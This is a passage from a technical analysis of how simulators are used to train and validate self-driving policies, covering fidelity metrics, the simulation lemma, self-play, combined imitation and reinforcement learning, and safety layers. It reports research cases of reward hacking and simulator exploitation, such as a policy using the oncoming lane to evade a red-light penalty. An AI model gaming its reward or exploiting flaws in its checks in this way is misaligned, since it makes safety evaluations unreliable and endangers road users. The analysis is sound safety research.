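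A constant error in the simulator would not affect the estimate, because subtracting one simulated average from the other cancels it. But the high correlation is weaker evidence about how the policy reacts, because the distance to the nearest vehicle depends largely on where the other vehicles were, which a reconstruction can copy from the recording. Neither quantity directly measures failures. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that an average may miss safety-critical cases and that their method assumes a representative sample of drives. When they tested a four-legged robot whose policy had learned in simulation, the correlation between its simulated and real errors was only 0.07, and the simulator barely improved the estimate.

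AlpaSim's traffic can also limit what a test shows. *Lao Siji* (2026) reports that in one track of the 2026 challenge, the other road users repeat their recorded movements. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* reports separate AlpaSim tests in which one policy had a collision rate of 6.9%, of which 5.3 percentage points were collisions from behind. These could have happened because the cars behind could not brake to avoid them, or because the policy braked for no reason.

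Waymo has published less evidence that its simulators are faithful. In *Simulation City*, the company wrote that events in simulation must predict events in the real world. Its newer system, the Waymo World Model, generates camera and lidar data for scenes as rare as a tornado or an elephant on the road. Waymo (2026) argues that this model stays realistic when the simulated route strays far from the recorded one, whereas reconstructions break down. The announcement gives no figures from matched drives, and there is no recording to check the images against once the simulation leaves the recorded route.

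According to Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026), one critic asked where the ground truth was. Waymo pointed to its crash record and to internal benchmarks of realism. The crash record is evidence that the cars drive safely, but it does not show how well the simulator predicts their failures.

Waabi, another developer of self-driving vehicles, does publish a score from matched drives. Its founder, Urtasun (2025), in *Simulator realism*, argues that comparing overall statistics is not enough. A car might brake hard equally often in both settings, but for imaginary pedestrians in simulation and for scraps of tyre on the road. Waabi therefore recreates individual real drives and calculates

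$$\text{realism score} = (1 - \text{average relative distance}) \times 100$$

from the gap between the simulated and real paths. Its simulator scored 99.7%. Urtasun does not define what the distance is relative to. If it is the distance travelled, a truck could be 1.5 metres off after 500 metres and still score 99.7%, and an error of that size to the side would put it partly in the next lane. The five example drives are all routine lane changes and merges, which reveal little about emergencies.

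*Cam2Sim* (Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues, 2026) compared a real car with two simulators on a 450-metre residential street in Munich. One simulator was a plain CARLA copy of the street, and the other added images reconstructed from a recording. The same policy steered three runs in each setting, all at a fixed 20 km/h.

| Measure | Real car | Reconstructed images | Plain CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
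| Difference from the recorded images (FID, lower is closer) | – | 37.7 | 245.9 |
| Runs completed | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Share of the path outside the driving corridor | 0% | 67.3% | not reported |

The plain CARLA runs ended after about a fifth of the route, two of them off the road and one in a crash. A team that relied on them would have rejected a policy that can drive this street. With the reconstructed images, the policy finished every run, but it was outside the corridor for two-thirds of the way, by an average of half a metre. An error of that size matters on a street where drivers pass parked vans with a metre to spare. Because the real car never failed, the test also leaves open the most important question, which is whether the simulator would have predicted a failure.

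### Scoring the behaviour of simulated road users

The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge (Montali et al.) scores simulated traffic without a real car. Each test starts with 1.1 seconds of recorded traffic. An entrant's model then simulates the next eight seconds 32 times, for up to 128 road users. The score depends on how probable the real outcome is, as estimated from those 32 simulations. If a real cyclist was riding at 18 km/h and the simulated cyclist's speed falls in the same narrow range in 8 of the 32 simulations, the estimated probability is 8/32, or 0.25.

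The scoring averages such probabilities over time for nine measures. Four concern speed and acceleration, three concern other road users (distance to the nearest object, collisions and time to collision), and two concern the road (distance to its edge and leaving it). The final score is a weighted average over all scenarios, with collisions and leaving the road counted double.

In 2023, a model in which every road user kept its last speed and direction scored 0.287, and the best entry scored 0.645. Copying the real outcome scored 0.722, the practical maximum. The scoring has since changed, and *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) lists the same model at 0.3985 on the 2025 test. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports 0.653 for a rule-based simulator on the 2024 test, but because of the scoring changes, this does not mean that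 the simulator beat the 2023 winner.

Rare conflicts barely affect the realism score, just as they barely affect the average loss in imitation learning. If one scenario in 1,000 contains a dangerous conflict and a model scores zero on those scenarios, its overall score falls by less than 0.001, whereas the two best entries of 2023 were 0.009 apart. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports that a model trained on 52 days of human driving had the highest realism score, 0.755, but a higher collision rate than policies that scored 0.725 and had learned mainly by driving among copies of themselves.

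The recordings contribute to the problem because they contain few collisions or near-collisions. Montali and colleagues also note that some entrants discarded simulated futures that contained collisions, which can remove crashes the automated car caused and make it look safer than it is. The 2023 rules left out anyone not yet visible when the simulation began, so a model could win without ever simulating a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van.

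A team can score conflicts separately. In the van example, it would collect recordings of pedestrians stepping out and compare how often real and simulated pedestrians stop, turn back or keep walking as a car approaches. These events are rare, which limits the precision of the comparison. If 10 of 40 recorded pedestrians kept walking, the 95% interval for the true share would run from roughly 12% to 38%. A simulator in which 15% keep walking and one in which 35% do would both be consistent with the recordings, although the second would expose the policy to more than twice as many dangerous encounters.

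## Why can a policy fail on the road after its simulator has passed validation?

A simulator that passes validation can still make a tiny error at each step, and over the hundreds of steps in a minute of driving, these can add up to a large error in the crash rate. Training also favours the behaviour with the highest reward, and some of the highest rewards are available only where the simulator is wrong.

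### How much can a small error matter?

The standard result on this question is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002. In its simplest form, it compares a simulated drive and a real drive by the same policy from the same starting state. Suppose that, from any state, the simulated and real next states differ with probability at most $e$. After one step, the two drives are still identical with probability at least $1-e$, and after $T$ steps with probability at least $(1-e)^T$. While they are identical, either both contain a crash or neither does. The two crash probabilities can therefore differ only because of drives that have separated:

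$$|P_{\text{road}} - P_{\text{sim}}| \le 1-(1-e)^T \le Te$$

The last step holds because the chance of at least one separation in $T$ steps is at most the sum of the chances at each step. Lobel and Parr (2024) use the same reasoning in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* to bound the error in a policy's total reward.

A policy that makes ten decisions a second takes 600 steps a minute. Suppose it never crashes in simulation, and the target for the road is at most one crash in a million minutes. The lemma guarantees this only if $600e \le 0.000001$, so $e$ can be at most about 1.7 in a billion. The reconstructed street in Munich, where the simulated car spent two-thirds of its path outside the driving corridor, was far less accurate than that.

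The bound describes the worst case, in which every separation leads to a crash. Lobel and Parr construct a pair of worlds where this happens. In driving terms, the simulated car drives on forever, while the real car has a probability $e$ of crashing at each step. Most simulator errors do much less harm. If the simulated car is always a millimetre to the left of the real one, the next states always differ, so $e = 1$ and the bound rules nothing out, yet the policy may drive well on the road. An error above 1.7 in a billion therefore doesn't prove that a policy is unsafe, but the lemma alone cannot show that it is safe.

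The lemma also requires the error to be small in every state the policy might reach, but engineers can measure it only in recorded states. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a version for this situation, with a bound that adds a term that grows with the difference between the policy under test and the policy that collected the data. If engineers validate a simulator on human driving, the guarantee weakens as the policy drives less like a human.

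### Why optimisation makes matters worse

Imagine a simulator in which other drivers always yield. Engineers compare it with 100,000 recorded merges by human drivers, who seldom pull into a gap of less than two seconds. Only ten of the merges were that tight, and in one of those ten the other driver failed to make room. The simulator is wrong only about that one merge, so its measured error is one in 100,000 and it passes validation.

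A policy that trains in this simulator learns that waiting takes time and that tight merges never end badly. Suppose it then chooses a tight gap in half of its merges. If one real driver in ten fails to yield, 5% of its merges on the road will go wrong, which is 5,000 times the error the engineers measured.

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) calls this simulator exploitation. It argues that average accuracy is the wrong goal for a simulator, because a policy can learn to return repeatedly to the one situation where the simulator fails. Errors in the other direction are less dangerous, because if the simulated drivers never yielded, the policy would avoid tight gaps and only lose time.

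The policy that does best in simulation can also be worse than the true best policy by up to twice the simulator's error on any one policy, as Lobel and Parr show. Suppose the simulator misjudges each policy's crash rate by up to three crashes per million drives. It may overstate the best policy's rate by three and understate another's by three. The team could then choose a policy that has six more crashes per million drives than the best one.

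In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained policies for the Estonian city of Tartu by self-play, in which copies of the policy control the other moving cars. In early experiments, the policies exploited the simulator's lack of a grip limit by taking sharp curves at speeds no real car could manage. The team then added a friction limit.

A policy can also fail on the road because the other drivers in its simulator did not behave like humans. Sisask and colleagues studied self-play, in which a policy trains against copies of itself. They set up 63 encounters in which a car on a side road, behind a give-way line, would collide with a car on the main road if neither changed speed. None ended in a collision, but in 59% the car on the main road gave way. Hiding the lines from the policy changed the outcome of only one encounter, so the copies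 had learned to avoid each other without using the rule that human drivers rely on. A human on the main road would expect the other car to wait, and Sisask and colleagues conclude that their policies rely too heavily on the cooperation of other vehicles. *SPACeR* (2025) also lists divergence from human behaviour among the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads.

### Testing in the simulator used for training

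More testing in the same simulator cannot reveal these errors. If the merging policy completes a million simulated merges without a collision, the 95% upper limit on its simulated collision rate is about three per million. But the simulated drivers yield every time, so the test gives no information about the 5% of real merges that would go wrong. An independent verification team, such as the one AMLAS-RL requires, may choose better scenarios than the developers did, but if it runs them in the same simulator, the other drivers will still always yield.

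Current tools make it easy to train and test a policy in the same simulator. AlpaSim, the simulator for the 2026 driving challenge, began as a way to evaluate policies. NVIDIA now also offers AlpaGym, which turns AlpaSim drives into training experience and lets developers build the reward from AlpaSim's measurements. Training this way can teach a policy to recover from its own small errors, which recordings rarely do. But a high AlpaSim score is then weaker evidence that the policy will drive safely on the road, because the policy may have adapted to AlpaSim's errors.

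### Possible remedies

A second simulator can reveal errors in the first if it doesn't share them. Suppose each simulator misses 10% of a policy's real faults. If they miss faults independently, together they miss only 1%. But if neither simulator includes inattentive drivers, both will miss any fault that only an inattentive driver would expose.

Sisask and colleagues tested their policies in CARLA and inspected 110 red-light violations by one of them. In about 16%, the car had used the oncoming lane to get around the stop line. This was reward hacking, because the training simulator drew the line across only one lane and so gave no penalty. The other 84% or so occurred because CARLA applies a stricter rule to cars that have already crossed the line when the light turns red. Testing in CARLA exposed a dangerous habit, but somebody had to watch the recordings to distinguish it from violations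 caused by the stricter rule. If a team keeps correcting its policy until it passes in CARLA, CARLA also gradually becomes a training simulator.

Domain randomisation can keep a policy from depending on one simulator's exact settings. Sisask and colleagues varied each car's response to steering and acceleration commands by up to 10% and hid the variation from the policy. Without this variation, their policies steered too much or too little in CARLA and made no meaningful progress. But CARLA is also a simulator, and the policies that Osiński and colleagues trained with randomisation did poorly on real roads.

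The range of variation has to include the real value. The Tartu simulator varies the coefficient of friction $\mu$ between 0.7 and 1.3. On a curve of radius $r$, a car can hold its line up to a speed of

$$v = \sqrt{\mu g r}$$

where $g$ is 9.81 m/s². With a radius of 20 metres and the lowest friction in the range, this is 42 km/h. On a snowy street where $\mu$ is only 0.3, it is 28 km/h. A policy that takes the curve at 40 km/h would be safe at every friction level it met in training and would slide off the road in winter.

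The most direct way to address exploitation is to revalidate the simulator on the states that the trained policy visits. Engineers would log the policy's simulated drives, see that many of its merges are tight, and collect real data on tight merges. They would then correct the simulator, retrain the policy and repeat the check, because the new policy may exploit a different error.

Dann and colleagues turn this idea into a search. They look for the simulator $M$ that solves

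$$\min_M \max_\pi \left|V_\pi(\text{real}) - V_\pi(M)\right|$$

where $V_\pi$ is the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect. To find the worst policy for a given simulator, they train one whose reward at each step is the estimated size of the simulator's error there. They prove that alternating between this search and new data collection converges under their assumptions. In experiments with a simple two-dimensional task, the method reduced prediction errors in the important regions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2.

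The new data is hard to collect on a public road, because testers cannot force their way into tight gaps just to see whether other drivers brake. The ten tight merges in the original recordings help, but they are too few to estimate precisely how often drivers fail to yield. A driver failed to yield in one of the ten, so the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.3% to 45%.

Training on a real vehicle avoids the simulator's errors. Evans, Betz and colleagues (2022), in *Bypassing the Simulation-to-reality Gap*, did this with a one-tenth-scale racing car. During training, a supervising program predicted where each steering command would take the car and replaced any that would lead to an unsafe position. The policy lost a point for each replacement. It learned to drive in two laps, or about ten minutes, without a crash, and afterwards drove better than a policy trained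 in a simulator.

The car was following a known track at a constant 2 m/s, and the supervisor used a mathematical model of the vehicle that could itself be wrong. A full-sized car could learn its own steering delay this way because it steers all the time, but it would learn almost nothing about pedestrians who step out from behind vans if that happens once in 10 million km. Imrie and colleagues also point out that fine-tuning on a physical system needs the same checks for accuracy, completeness, relevance and balance as training in a simulator.

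### GIGAFLOW

Apple's GIGAFLOW experiment tested how well a policy can learn to drive from simulation alone. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained the policy for 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, without any recordings of humans. The training took less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors and cost under $5 per million km.

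Each simulated world contains up to 150 road users. One network controls all of them, including the pedestrians, but random settings make some cautious and others willing to run red lights or drive against the traffic. Up to 5% of road users occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% sometimes brake sharply for no reason. The policy cannot see other road users' settings, so it cannot count on them to yield, and this protects against the merging problem much better than a simulator in which every driver is polite.

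In a long test in GIGAFLOW itself, the trained policy averaged more than 3 million km, or 17.5 years of driving, between incidents. The test had less random disturbance than training, and every other road user had settings that put safety first. The result is therefore not comparable to the US figure of one police-reported crash per 829,000 km that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite.

Incidents became so rare that software bugs accounted for many of the remaining ones. For example, the simulator counted some cars as leaving the road when they crossed gaps of less than a millimetre between lanes. These gaps existed only in the map files. The team found such bugs by watching recordings of incidents. This works well for errors that cause simulated crashes, but an error that hides a crash, such as a collision check that misses a contact, leaves no incident to watch.

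Without further training, the policy then outperformed the best specialised systems on the benchmarks of three other simulators: CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax. In nuPlan, it had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios, and the team attributed none to the policy. In Waymax, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. The team blamed the simulated traffic for 55.6% of these and impossible starting positions for 41.7%, which left five that the policy could have avoided.

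Each Waymax scenario covers less than 100 metres, so together they cover less than 4,410 km. Five avoidable collisions in that distance mean at least one every 882 km, compared with one incident in 3 million km in GIGAFLOW. The Waymax scenarios include many merges and difficult turns, so they should produce more collisions per kilometre than ordinary driving. Even so, the difference shows that an incident rate means little unless the reader knows which simulator and scenarios produced it.

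The three benchmarks are also less independent than they seem. GIGAFLOW trains on distorted copies of CARLA's maps, so CARLA's roads were partly familiar to the policy. Policies that Sisask and colleagues trained only on the map of Tartu scored about 30 out of 100 on a set of CARLA routes where GIGAFLOW scored 93. The researchers suspect unfamiliar tight turns were one reason. The traffic in nuPlan and Waymax uses variants of the same formula, which calculates a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap ahead, with no term for inattention.

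In all three tests, the policy received the positions of other road users, not camera images. GIGAFLOW does not model objects that block the view, so during training the policy could observe a nearby pedestrian even behind a parked van. It therefore had no reason to slow down for a van that might be hiding someone. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues acknowledge that they worked entirely in simulation and that claims about the physical world must wait for methods of transferring the policy to real vehicles.

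Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues have since reproduced GIGAFLOW's benchmark results in *Announcing OpenGigaflow*, using an open version that needs only one graphics processor for training. Like the original, it trains on CARLA's maps, so the reproduction confirms that the method works but does not make the CARLA test any more independent.

### What success in several simulators supports

In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) extended self-play to policies that use cameras. They first trained a policy in a world of plain boxes, then used real images to adapt only the part of the network that interprets images. In HUGSIM, a simulator with photorealistic images, the policy scored 38.5 on average, while the same network scored 35.7 after training on human driving. In the most extreme scenarios, however, the self-play policy scored 21.6 and the version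 trained on human driving scored 32.5. A safety team cares most about those scenarios, so the average would be a poor guide for it.

The policy that KE:SAI released in November 2026 learned only by imitating recordings, so it could not have exploited a simulator's errors during training. On each of six benchmarks, it used the same network weights and performed about as well as the best published policy trained under comparable conditions. It also scored higher in AlpaSim than NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1, although it trained on about 1,800 hours of data and Alpamayo 1 trained on 80,000. Those 1,800 hours included 124 from nuPlan and seven from AlpaSim's training scenes, so some of the test material may have resembled its training data. Matching the best comparable policy also does not show how often either one crashes.

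Success in several simulators is good evidence that a policy doesn't depend on a quirk of one of them. The evidence is stronger when the simulators differ in their maps, traffic and vehicle physics, and when the developers did not use the results to adjust the policy. A team could reasonably use these results to decide which policy to take to a test track.

Agreement between simulators doesn't give a crash rate for the road, because they can share the same mistake. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a strong correlation between pseudo-simulation and closed-loop results in nuPlan across 83 planners. This supports using pseudo-simulation in place of the closed-loop test, since it takes less compute, but neither set of results came from a road. If no simulator hides pedestrians behind parked vans, a policy can succeed in all of them and still drive past a parked van at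 50 km/h. To find that fault, testers need a simulator that blocks the policy's view, and then a track test with a real van and a pedestrian dummy.

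## What has to be analysed when a policy learns from both recordings and simulation?

NVIDIA and Waymo use both imitation of recorded driving and reinforcement learning, whereas the GIGAFLOW policy learned without recordings of humans and the policy that KE:SAI released learned without reinforcement learning. Typically, a network first imitates recorded driving, so that it keeps its lane, follows other cars and stops at lights much as people do. It then practises by reinforcement learning, usually in a simulator, where it can experience the crashes that recordings of careful drivers lack.

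For such a policy, the dataset has to be analysed for the imitation stage and the simulator for the reinforcement learning stage. The stages also interact, because reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour learned by imitation and can strengthen or erase it.

### Imitation with a penalty for crashing

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, were by their own account the first to combine the two methods on a large amount of real driving data. The team, mostly from Waymo, used over 100,000 miles of human driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. It applied both methods together instead of one after the other, looking for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

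$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi(a \mid s)\right]$$

The first term is the discounted reward from simulated driving. The second term increases as the policy gives more probability to the recorded driver's action $a$ in each recorded situation $s$, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Both terms guide the policy in situations similar to the recorded ones, but where the recordings contain no example, the policy has to rely mainly on the reward.

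The reward consists of only two penalties. If the nearest vehicle is $d$ metres away and $d$ is less than 1, the policy loses $1-d$ points per time step, so it loses 0.4 points per step when it passes a parked van at 0.6 metres. A similar penalty begins one metre inside the edge of the road and reaches 2 points one metre beyond it. The reward leaves out speed, lanes and red lights because the policy is supposed to learn about them by imitation. With a discount factor of 0.92 and recordings at 15 steps per second, a collision two seconds away counts for only 8% of its full penalty, so the policy has to learn to slow down early for a van mostly from the demonstrations.

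Lu and colleagues identified difficult segments by training a classifier to predict whether another Waymo planner would have a collision or near miss in each one. The table shows results for policies trained on the hardest 10% of segments, where a failure is a collision or a departure from the road. Closed-loop imitation makes whole simulated drives resemble human ones, but has no explicit penalty for crashing.

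| Policy | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, unselected test set | Distance covered, relative to the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Both combined | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

The drop from 4.21% to 2.59% is the paper's well-known 38% reduction. In about 1,200 test segments, that means roughly 31 failures instead of 51. On the unselected test set, the combined policy did slightly worse than closed-loop imitation, but the difference is within the variation between training runs. It also covered less distance, which may have prevented some failures. In a further experiment, a small reward for progress recovered much of the distance without a major loss of safety.

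All these results come from simulation, and the other road users only replayed their recorded movements. Lu and colleagues sorted 40 failures of each of the two better policies, the combined one and closed-loop imitation, by cause. In 15 of the combined policy's failures and six of the imitation policy's, another road user ran into the car after it left its recorded path. Real drivers might have braked in these cases. But seven of the combined policy's failures involved moving into another lane, and none of the imitation policy's did. The sample is small, but the reward has no term for lanes, so reinforcement learning may have weakened the lane-keeping that the policy learned from imitation.

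Lu and colleagues named reactive road users as a next step. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls replayed traffic insufficient and describes reactive simulation as essential for reinforcement learning. It gives no figures on how reactive traffic changes the 2022 result.

### What enters at each stage

NVIDIA has published unusually detailed documentation of its Alpamayo models, which plan a path and write a short explanation of it. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes the first four stages in the table. The last two stages come from later releases, and no single published model is known to have gone through all six.

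| Stage | What the network learns from | What determines a good answer |
|---|---|---|
| General training | 3.7 million questions and answers about the physical world | The supplied answers |
| Imitation | 80,000 hours of driving in 25 countries | The recorded driver |
| Explanations | 700,000 driving clips with written reasons | Human annotators and models such as GPT-5 |
| Reinforcement learning on recordings | The model's own answers for such clips | A judge model, fixed rules and the recorded path |
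| Reinforcement learning in AlpaSim | Drives in reconstructed scenes | The developer's reward |
| Distillation | The large model's outputs | The large model |

The fourth stage uses reinforcement learning without a driving simulator, so it does not fit the usual division between datasets for supervised learning and simulators for reinforcement learning. The model generates several explanations and paths for a recorded clip, and training favours those that score above the group's average. An analyst therefore has to examine the judge model as well as the recordings.

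The judge's grades can mislead if they are the only check on the policy. When NVIDIA rewarded only the quality of the explanations, their average grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the planned paths moved slightly further from the human driver's, and the share of explanations that matched the planned action fell from 62% to 53%. When NVIDIA also rewarded consistency and safety, that share rose to 83%, and close encounters with other road users fell from 6.9% to 3.7%.

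That work used AlpaSim only for testing. Reinforcement learning inside AlpaSim came later, with NVIDIA's *AlpaGym*, a code repository that so far supports one model, the already trained Alpamayo 1.5.

NVIDIA's example reward adds points for progress and subtracts 10 for a collision, 5 for leaving the road and 0.01 times the distance from the recorded path. If progress runs from 0 to 1 over a drive, Knox and colleagues' method gives a tolerated crash rate of about 9.5%, ignoring the small distance term. NVIDIA presents the reward as a simple starting point, so a developer would have to justify its replacement in the safety case.

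The car may run yet another network. Nikkei Business' *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), a report on an industry summit, describes how NVIDIA shrinks the 34-billion-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super to about 2 billion parameters for use on board. The small network could copy the large one well on average but fail to reproduce its response to a rare situation, so testing only the large one is not enough.

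Waymo has published less detail. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two training loops. In the inner loop, the driving model learns by reinforcement learning in a simulator, with rewards based on a second model called the Critic. In the outer loop, the Critic flags poor driving on real roads, and Waymo generates better alternatives as new training data. Waymo then tests the improved driving model in the simulator, where the Critic checks the corrections.

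Waymo's driverless mileage now far exceeds its recordings of manual driving. For the corrected examples, a dataset auditor now has to check whether the human drove well, how Waymo generated the better alternative, and who reviewed that alternative.

Waymo's driving model, simulator and Critic all derive from one foundation model. If that model represents unlit cyclists poorly, the car may overlook them, the simulator may rarely produce them and the Critic may fail to flag the mistake. Waymo warns that without a discerning Critic, the driving model risks "grading its own homework". The company also uses complaints from riders and residents to find problems, and these are valuable because they do not depend on the foundation model. The same concern applies to Alpamayo 2 Super, which NVIDIA offers as a teacher for smaller models, a data labeller and a critic for evaluation.

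### Simulators learned from recordings

In older simulators, programmers wrote the rules that simulated drivers followed, and an auditor could read those rules. Many newer simulators learn from recordings, as driving policies do. An auditor still has to check how faithful these simulators are, but now also has to check their training data.

NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* describes a traffic model in AlpaGym that learned how road users react. Such a model is unreliable for behaviour missing from its training recordings. Each of AlpaSim's reconstructed scenes starts from a street that a car with cameras drove along, so if the fleet stops recording at 10 p.m., the dataset and the simulator both lack scenes from later at night.

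Generative world models are meant to fill such gaps. Waymo argues that simulators trained only on a company's own drives learn from limited experience. Its World Model therefore builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large collection of videos, and can turn a daytime scene into night. The audit then has to cover those videos too, but Waymo does not describe their contents. The videos may also misrepresent how often things happen, since people seldom film uneventful drives.

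A dataset that suits the policy can be unsuitable for the simulator. For Alpamayo's explanations, human annotators discarded clips that showed illegal or unsafe driving, which makes sense for a policy that will copy the driver. But a traffic model needs recordings of bad driving, because otherwise its simulated drivers will not run red lights. Developers can draw both datasets from the same recordings, but they have to select the clips for each by different rules.

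### Too few cyclists at night

Suppose a company's recordings show its drivers passing cyclists 20,000 times, but only 200 of these passes (1%) took place at night, compared with 10% in the intended ODD. At night, cyclists notice potholes late and sometimes swerve around them. If a car is passing closely, these swerves cause a collision once in 5,000 passes, compared with once in 50,000 by day. All these figures are invented.

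Suppose also that the drivers left plenty of room at night, and that the policy learned to do the same despite having few examples.

The company then trains a traffic model on the same recordings. On average, 200 night passes include only 0.04 dangerous swerves, so the recordings probably contain none, and the simulated cyclists ride at night as they do by day. The policy loses an average of 5 points by waiting until there is room for a wide pass, and 50,000 points in a collision. In the simulator, a close pass at night loses an average of $50{,}000/50{,}000 = 1$ point, so reinforcement learning replaces the wide pass with a close one. On the road, the close pass would lose an average of $50{,}000/5{,}000 = 10$ points, so waiting would be better.

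Testing in the same simulator hides the mistake. If the test scenes also come from these recordings, a million passes include 10,000 at night, with 0.2 expected collisions. A million passes in the ODD include 100,000 at night, with 20 expected collisions. The test underestimates night collisions by a factor of 100 because it includes a tenth as many night passes as the ODD, and each has a tenth of the real collision risk.

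The company has to correct the simulated cyclists first. Otherwise, even with more demonstrations of careful night driving, reinforcement learning would erase the habit again. The correction requires better evidence of how cyclists ride in the dark. Turning daytime scenes into night scenes would help the policy recognise cyclists, but the cyclists in those scenes would still ride as if they could see the potholes.

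### Tracing every stage

An analyst can find such a gap only if the origins of each stage are recorded. The record should list the recordings and the rule that selected them, the people or models that labelled them, the simulator version, the reward and the network that training started from. A combined analysis can then track one indicator from the dataset audit through the whole process. In the example, that indicator would be the number of night passes in the demonstrations, in the traffic model's training data, in the reconstructed scenes, in the completed training drives and in the tests.

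Outsiders often cannot check what was left out of a training set. KE:SAI notes that NVIDIA released the weights of Alpamayo 1 but neither its training recipe nor its recordings. The paper says NVIDIA probably selected the recordings from more than a million hours of driving. Without the selection rule, nobody outside the company can tell whether the selection removed recordings of night-time cyclists along with uneventful driving.

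### Checking that good habits survive

*Alpamayo-R1* limits how far reinforcement learning can change the policy by penalising its divergence from the imitation-trained model. In a situation $s$, the divergence is

$$D(s) = \sum_a \pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}$$

If the old policy left plenty of room for a cyclist 99% of the time and the new one does so 1% of the time, $D$ is about 4.5. The penalty discourages this change, but a large enough gain in simulated reward would outweigh it. The change would also barely show in the average divergence. If one decision in 10,000 involves a cyclist at night, the reversal adds 0.00045 to the average, as much as a shift from 50% to 51.5% in an everyday choice between two equally good actions.

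Developers therefore need to compare the policies before and after reinforcement learning, one behaviour at a time. They can give both policies the same recorded night scenes and measure how much room each plans to leave. This open-loop test suits the comparison because it uses real images and does not depend on the simulated cyclists, although it is a poor measure of how well a policy drives. Where the plans differ, experienced drivers can judge whether the new one is better. Developers should also check lane keeping this way, given the failures that Lu and colleagues found.

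### Keeping test data out of everything

With a learned simulator, developers have to keep the test recordings out of the traffic model's training data and any reconstructed scene used for training, as well as out of the policy's own training data. Otherwise the simulated drivers in a test may repeat behaviour that the traffic model memorised from the original recording, which would make the simulator look more accurate than it is. The test recordings also have to be kept out of the training data for judge models and labelling models.

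Lu and colleagues put all the recordings from one vehicle on one day in the same split, but the training and test drives both took place in San Francisco and may have shared streets. *Alpamayo-R1* separated its test data by region, which is stricter. NVIDIA leaves AlpaGym's users to set aside their own test scenes. Judging by NVIDIA's storage figures, the full public set has about 1,000 scenes. NVIDIA tested Alpamayo 2 Super on 913 scenes reconstructed from its own recordings, so anyone who trains on the full public set would have to check whether it overlaps with those scenes before repeating the test.

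Separating training and test data by region does not work for a model like Genie 3, because its training videos could include almost any street. It is safer to test on recordings made after every model involved had finished training. These run out quickly in a process like Waymo's outer loop, because a failure on the road can no longer serve as an independent test once it becomes training data. A company could reserve a random share of the failures it finds only for testing, but the policy would then lose some of its most useful training examples.

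## Can a safety layer in the car make up for what the analysis cannot show?

If a company's recordings contain too few cyclists at night, a second program in the car could still catch some of the resulting mistakes. This program, called a safety layer or safety monitor, checks each path that the policy plans and replaces unsafe ones. The approach is attractive because checking a path is easier than planning one, since nobody can write down how to drive through a city. For example, a few lines of code can test whether a path crosses the stop line at a red light.

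### SafetyNet: checking every planned path

Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *SafetyNet*, put such a layer on a real car in San Francisco. The team, from a Toyota subsidiary, trained a planner by imitation on 300 hours of human driving. The planner receives the road users that a perception system has detected, a map, the traffic lights and the route. It outputs a path with a position, speed and acceleration for each moment, and the layer then takes four steps:

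1. Feasibility: it compares the path's acceleration, curvature and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) with limits from tests of the real vehicle.
2. Legality: it rejects a path that runs a red light or stop sign, violates someone's right of way or leaves the drivable surface.
3. Collision: a separate model predicts where other road users will be. The layer rejects a path that overlaps with these positions or leaves too little time or distance.
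4. Fallback: if the path passes, the car follows it. Otherwise the layer generates simple alternatives along the lane, such as keeping a distance or making an emergency stop. It runs the same checks on them and chooses the passing path closest to the original.

The team tested the system in closed loop on recorded scenes. The simulated road users could brake for the car but otherwise kept to their recorded paths.

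| Events per 1,000 simulated miles | Planner alone | Planner with safety layer |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Falling well behind the human driver | 213.9 | 277.0 |

The layer prevented 95% of the collisions, and it also worked with planners trained on much less data. Some of the mistakes it caught came from training. The planner cut corners and treated large vehicles as if they were car-sized. It also sometimes failed to yield to oncoming traffic, which the team traced to the random shifts in position they had added to reduce compounding error.

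However, 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles is one every 350 km. The count includes passing within 5 cm of an obstacle or the road's edge, so it is not comparable with crash statistics, but the rate is far too high for a driverless car. Vitelli and colleagues attribute most of the failures that the layer missed to it not limiting how close the car came to the lane boundary and not fully allowing for uncertain predictions. In one case, the car was near the dividing line when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed.

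The system drove more than 150 miles on the road with safety drivers on board, and the layer was in control 7.9% of the time. At the simulated collision rate, a car would have a 50% chance of covering 150 miles without a collision. The drives show that the system can handle city traffic, but they are too short to confirm the simulated rate.

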